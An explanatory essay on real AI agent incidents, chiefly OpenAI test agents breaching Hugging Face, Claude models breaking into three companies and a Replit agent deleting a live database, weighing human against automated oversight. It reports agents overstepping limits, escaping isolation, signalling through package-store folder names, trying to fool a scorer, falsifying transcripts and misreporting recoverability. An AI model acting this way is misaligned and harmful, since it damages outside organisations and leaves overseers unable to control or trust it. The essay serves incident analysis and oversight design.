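In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database after its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Nobody could have intervened between the agent's command and the deletion, and the harm stayed small because the deletion was reversible. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents work on from live ones, which also protects users who aren't watching.

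### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment, without the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent did most of the damage.

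METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they could all fetch software from the same internal package store, and they used folder names there as messages.

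Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as answers, but they thought the codes were useless because they expected the scoring program to check how the agents had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Expecting an automated check can therefore lead agents to look for a way around it, even if the check doesn't exist.

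OpenAI's staff had several chances to step in before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package store | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online |
| June 27 | Scanned the research network | Responders traced the scan to the test, and on-call staff advised that it could continue |
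| July 4–5 | Crashed the store after taking control of it | Responders took it offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 8 | Got around the repairs and reached the internet again | No response reported until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No response reported until July 19 |
| July 19–20 | Took over part of OpenAI's own systems | Responders stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

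A human check could have worked in the time available. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, the responders knew that agents were using the package store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, since new runs began in July, but properly investigating the message board could have. Incident response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance even after the outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

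Approving every action would not have been practical. Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. At the eight seconds per request that participants took in the simulated day described earlier, one person would have needed about 38 hours to review them all. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator access in several of its computer clusters.

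A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security signals flagged the intrusion, and the company's staff then contained it. Many of the agents' runs had already ended on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't establish. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The change suggests that this signal took longer. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

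Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira thought, based on the evidence, that the agent was exploring what it could do rather than trying to break things.

### Three companies breached by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, a total of three. A human error in the set-up had made this possible. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, so the test machines could reach the internet even though Claude had been told in its instructions that they couldn't.

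In the first incident, the test's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued, and nobody intervened.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. The registry's automated security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them was a security company's automated scanner, which installs new packages to look for malware. The hidden code stole the scanner's credentials, and Claude used them to go further into that company's systems.

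In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then noticed that the machine had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

Nobody was watching these runs as they happened. The earliest dates from April, and Anthropic's staff found all three incidents in July. The two companies they managed to reach had noticed nothing. A human monitor would have had a fair chance of catching the second incident, because Claude spent a long time trying to get an email address, then a phone number, then money to pay for the phone number, before it published anything. A simpler safeguard, a program that tested each machine's internet access before the run began, could have prevented all three incidents without anyone reading a transcript.

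The person who stops an agent sometimes works outside the organization running it. In runs described by the UK AI Security Institute, malicious code from an agent reached an outside software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. Proposed changes to shared software take effect only if a maintainer accepts them, and maintainers can usually take as long as they like to decide, which makes this an unusually favourable setting for a human check. A registry where anyone can publish a package doesn't require this approval.

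An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and the government received notice only months later. Any human checks on the government's side that depended on that notice could not begin until then.

### Whether greater capability changes the answer

More capable agents can exceed their limits more often than less capable ones. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in a fully simulated environment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task several times as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off, so the result describes the models' tendencies, not the risk to a customer. Anthropic's three incidents suggest the opposite, since only the newest of the three models stopped itself. However, the models faced different situations, and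 Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions.

Whether an agent exceeds its permissions may depend more on the situation than on the model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had a language model continue it by playing the user. Each continuation put the agent in one of three situations: it could access a colleague's password, a file it needed was locked, or the user asked questions without requesting any changes. The study ran 900 tests across three agents.

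The agents overreached in 1% to 94% of tests, depending on the agent and the situation. They used the colleague's password in only 1% to 6% of tests. When an instruction file explicitly forbade getting around the lock, two agents stopped doing so entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, continued. A clear rule can therefore prevent much overreach, though a company would have to test whether its own agent obeys. Each test lasted at most three exchanges, so it couldn't detect overreach that builds up over days. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were often more likely to join the message board.

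How much harm an overreach does depends heavily on what the agent can do next. On May 8, an agent at OpenAI that needed a file from the internet tried to get out through the package store and failed. Agents that later made the same attempt succeeded, some by finding previously unknown flaws. Skill isn't always necessary, since the Claude models did their damage by exploiting weak passwords and unprotected pages. But a skilled agent can escape limits that would have kept a weaker agent's overreach harmless, so a new model could overreach less often and still do more harm in total.

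Harm also spreads faster when agents share what they find. On July 11, an agent first obtained internal data from one of Hugging Face's servers. Twenty-six minutes later, the company's credentials were on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them. Total harm depends on how quickly it accumulates as well as how long it continues, so a response fast enough for one agent may be too slow for seven hundred.

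A reviewer who saw these actions one at a time would have had trouble understanding them. Creating a folder in a package store, for example, looks like routine work, and she would have recognised it as a message only if she had read the folder's name and known that other agents would read it too. Even the investigators had more than a thousand long transcripts to review, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, so that the recorded command was not the one that had run. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, and OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its own monitors use.

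The agents' private reasoning was easier to follow because they wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer. They had less reason to disguise this reasoning because it wasn't addressed to a reviewer, unlike the explanations that Anthropic withholds from its automated check. Such reasoning may become a less reliable guide if agents learn that monitors read it.

Persuasion could weaken a human check further. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, including champion debaters. The experiments did not involve permission requests, and a reviewer who can see that a command deletes a database has more evidence to judge by than someone listening to a debate. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers. The agents concentrated on the automated scorer. A company can reduce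 the danger by showing the reviewer the action and its likely effects without the agent's argument for it.

Together, these changes make stopping a harmful action more valuable, but they also make a person who approves actions one at a time less likely to stop it.

### More people or more programs

The best evidence for more human checks is that people recognised the strange behaviour at OpenAI early. Probably no one had written a rule against agents leaving each other notes in a package store, but the internal team that saw the message board in May and the responders in June could both tell that something was wrong. The maintainer who turned away malicious code is another example. In both cases, people were looking at a pattern or a finished piece of work, with time to think, rather than answering a stream of prompts.

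The main arguments for automated checks are speed and volume. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which a model reads the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, the automated reviewer from its coding product would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. However, OpenAI already knew what to look for in both cases, and an alarm is useful only if ordinary runs seldom set it off. An earlier alarm might not have helped, since on-call staff let the test continue after a monitoring tool raised one on June 27.

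Automated checks can also hinder people trying to stop the harm. When Hugging Face's responders tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis, which would usually take days, in hours. A company without a suitable model ready could lose much more time.

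### Incidents without a denominator

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents built by large AI companies did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test or made up results. The problem is therefore not confined to one company. But nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period, or how many of those had a person checking, so the count can't show whether agents do less harm when a person is checking.

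In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, ended in a break-in at an outside company. BTW Media points out that this isn't a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, test, configuration and opportunity. Many of them may have given Claude no real way to reach an outside company. Among runs in which it could easily do so, the share could be far higher.

The conditions were also unlike ordinary use because both OpenAI and Anthropic had removed safeguards that protect their customers. In a test OpenAI built after the breach, models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of a released product. The same models would therefore probably do this less often for a customer than the incidents suggest.

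Other biases work in the opposite direction. Companies find incidents only where they look, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into would not have known without Anthropic's call. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. In Anthropic's incidents, however, the models mistook real systems for part of a test.

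Incident reports also pass through the company that had the incident. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment, stands by its conclusions, and believes the redactions removed nothing important to those conclusions. But its investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced some drafting decisions. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

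### Pausing a whole run

The companies added more automated monitoring, but they also had people stop entire programmes of work. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day its review found the first suspicious runs. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it.

A decision like this is a human check on thousands of agents at once. The person making it can look at evidence from many runs, has more than a few seconds to decide, and makes such decisions rarely enough that approval fatigue should matter little. A mistaken pause wastes the company's time and computing resources, but the work can usually restart. However, OpenAI's staff already had the power to stop the test in June and didn't use it.

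OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure whether an alert is a false alarm. A model now monitors the reasoning and actions of agents in training and testing, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. In June, the people on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have had to show that the alarm was false.

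This reduces the need to understand an unfamiliar attack quickly, but it causes more unnecessary pauses. If false alarms are frequent, staff may dismiss them, much as Knight Capital's employees ignored the emails about their router. If the first alert had come only when Hugging Face's server disclosed the company's credentials, an hour's delay would have been too long to keep them off the message board. It would still have been short enough to stop the agents before they first ran commands on the company's servers, more than eleven hours after the disclosure.

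The rule leaves the decision to employees whose company loses time whenever they pause, but much of the harm in July fell on Hugging Face. These employees may therefore accept more risk than an outsider would, especially when a product release is due.
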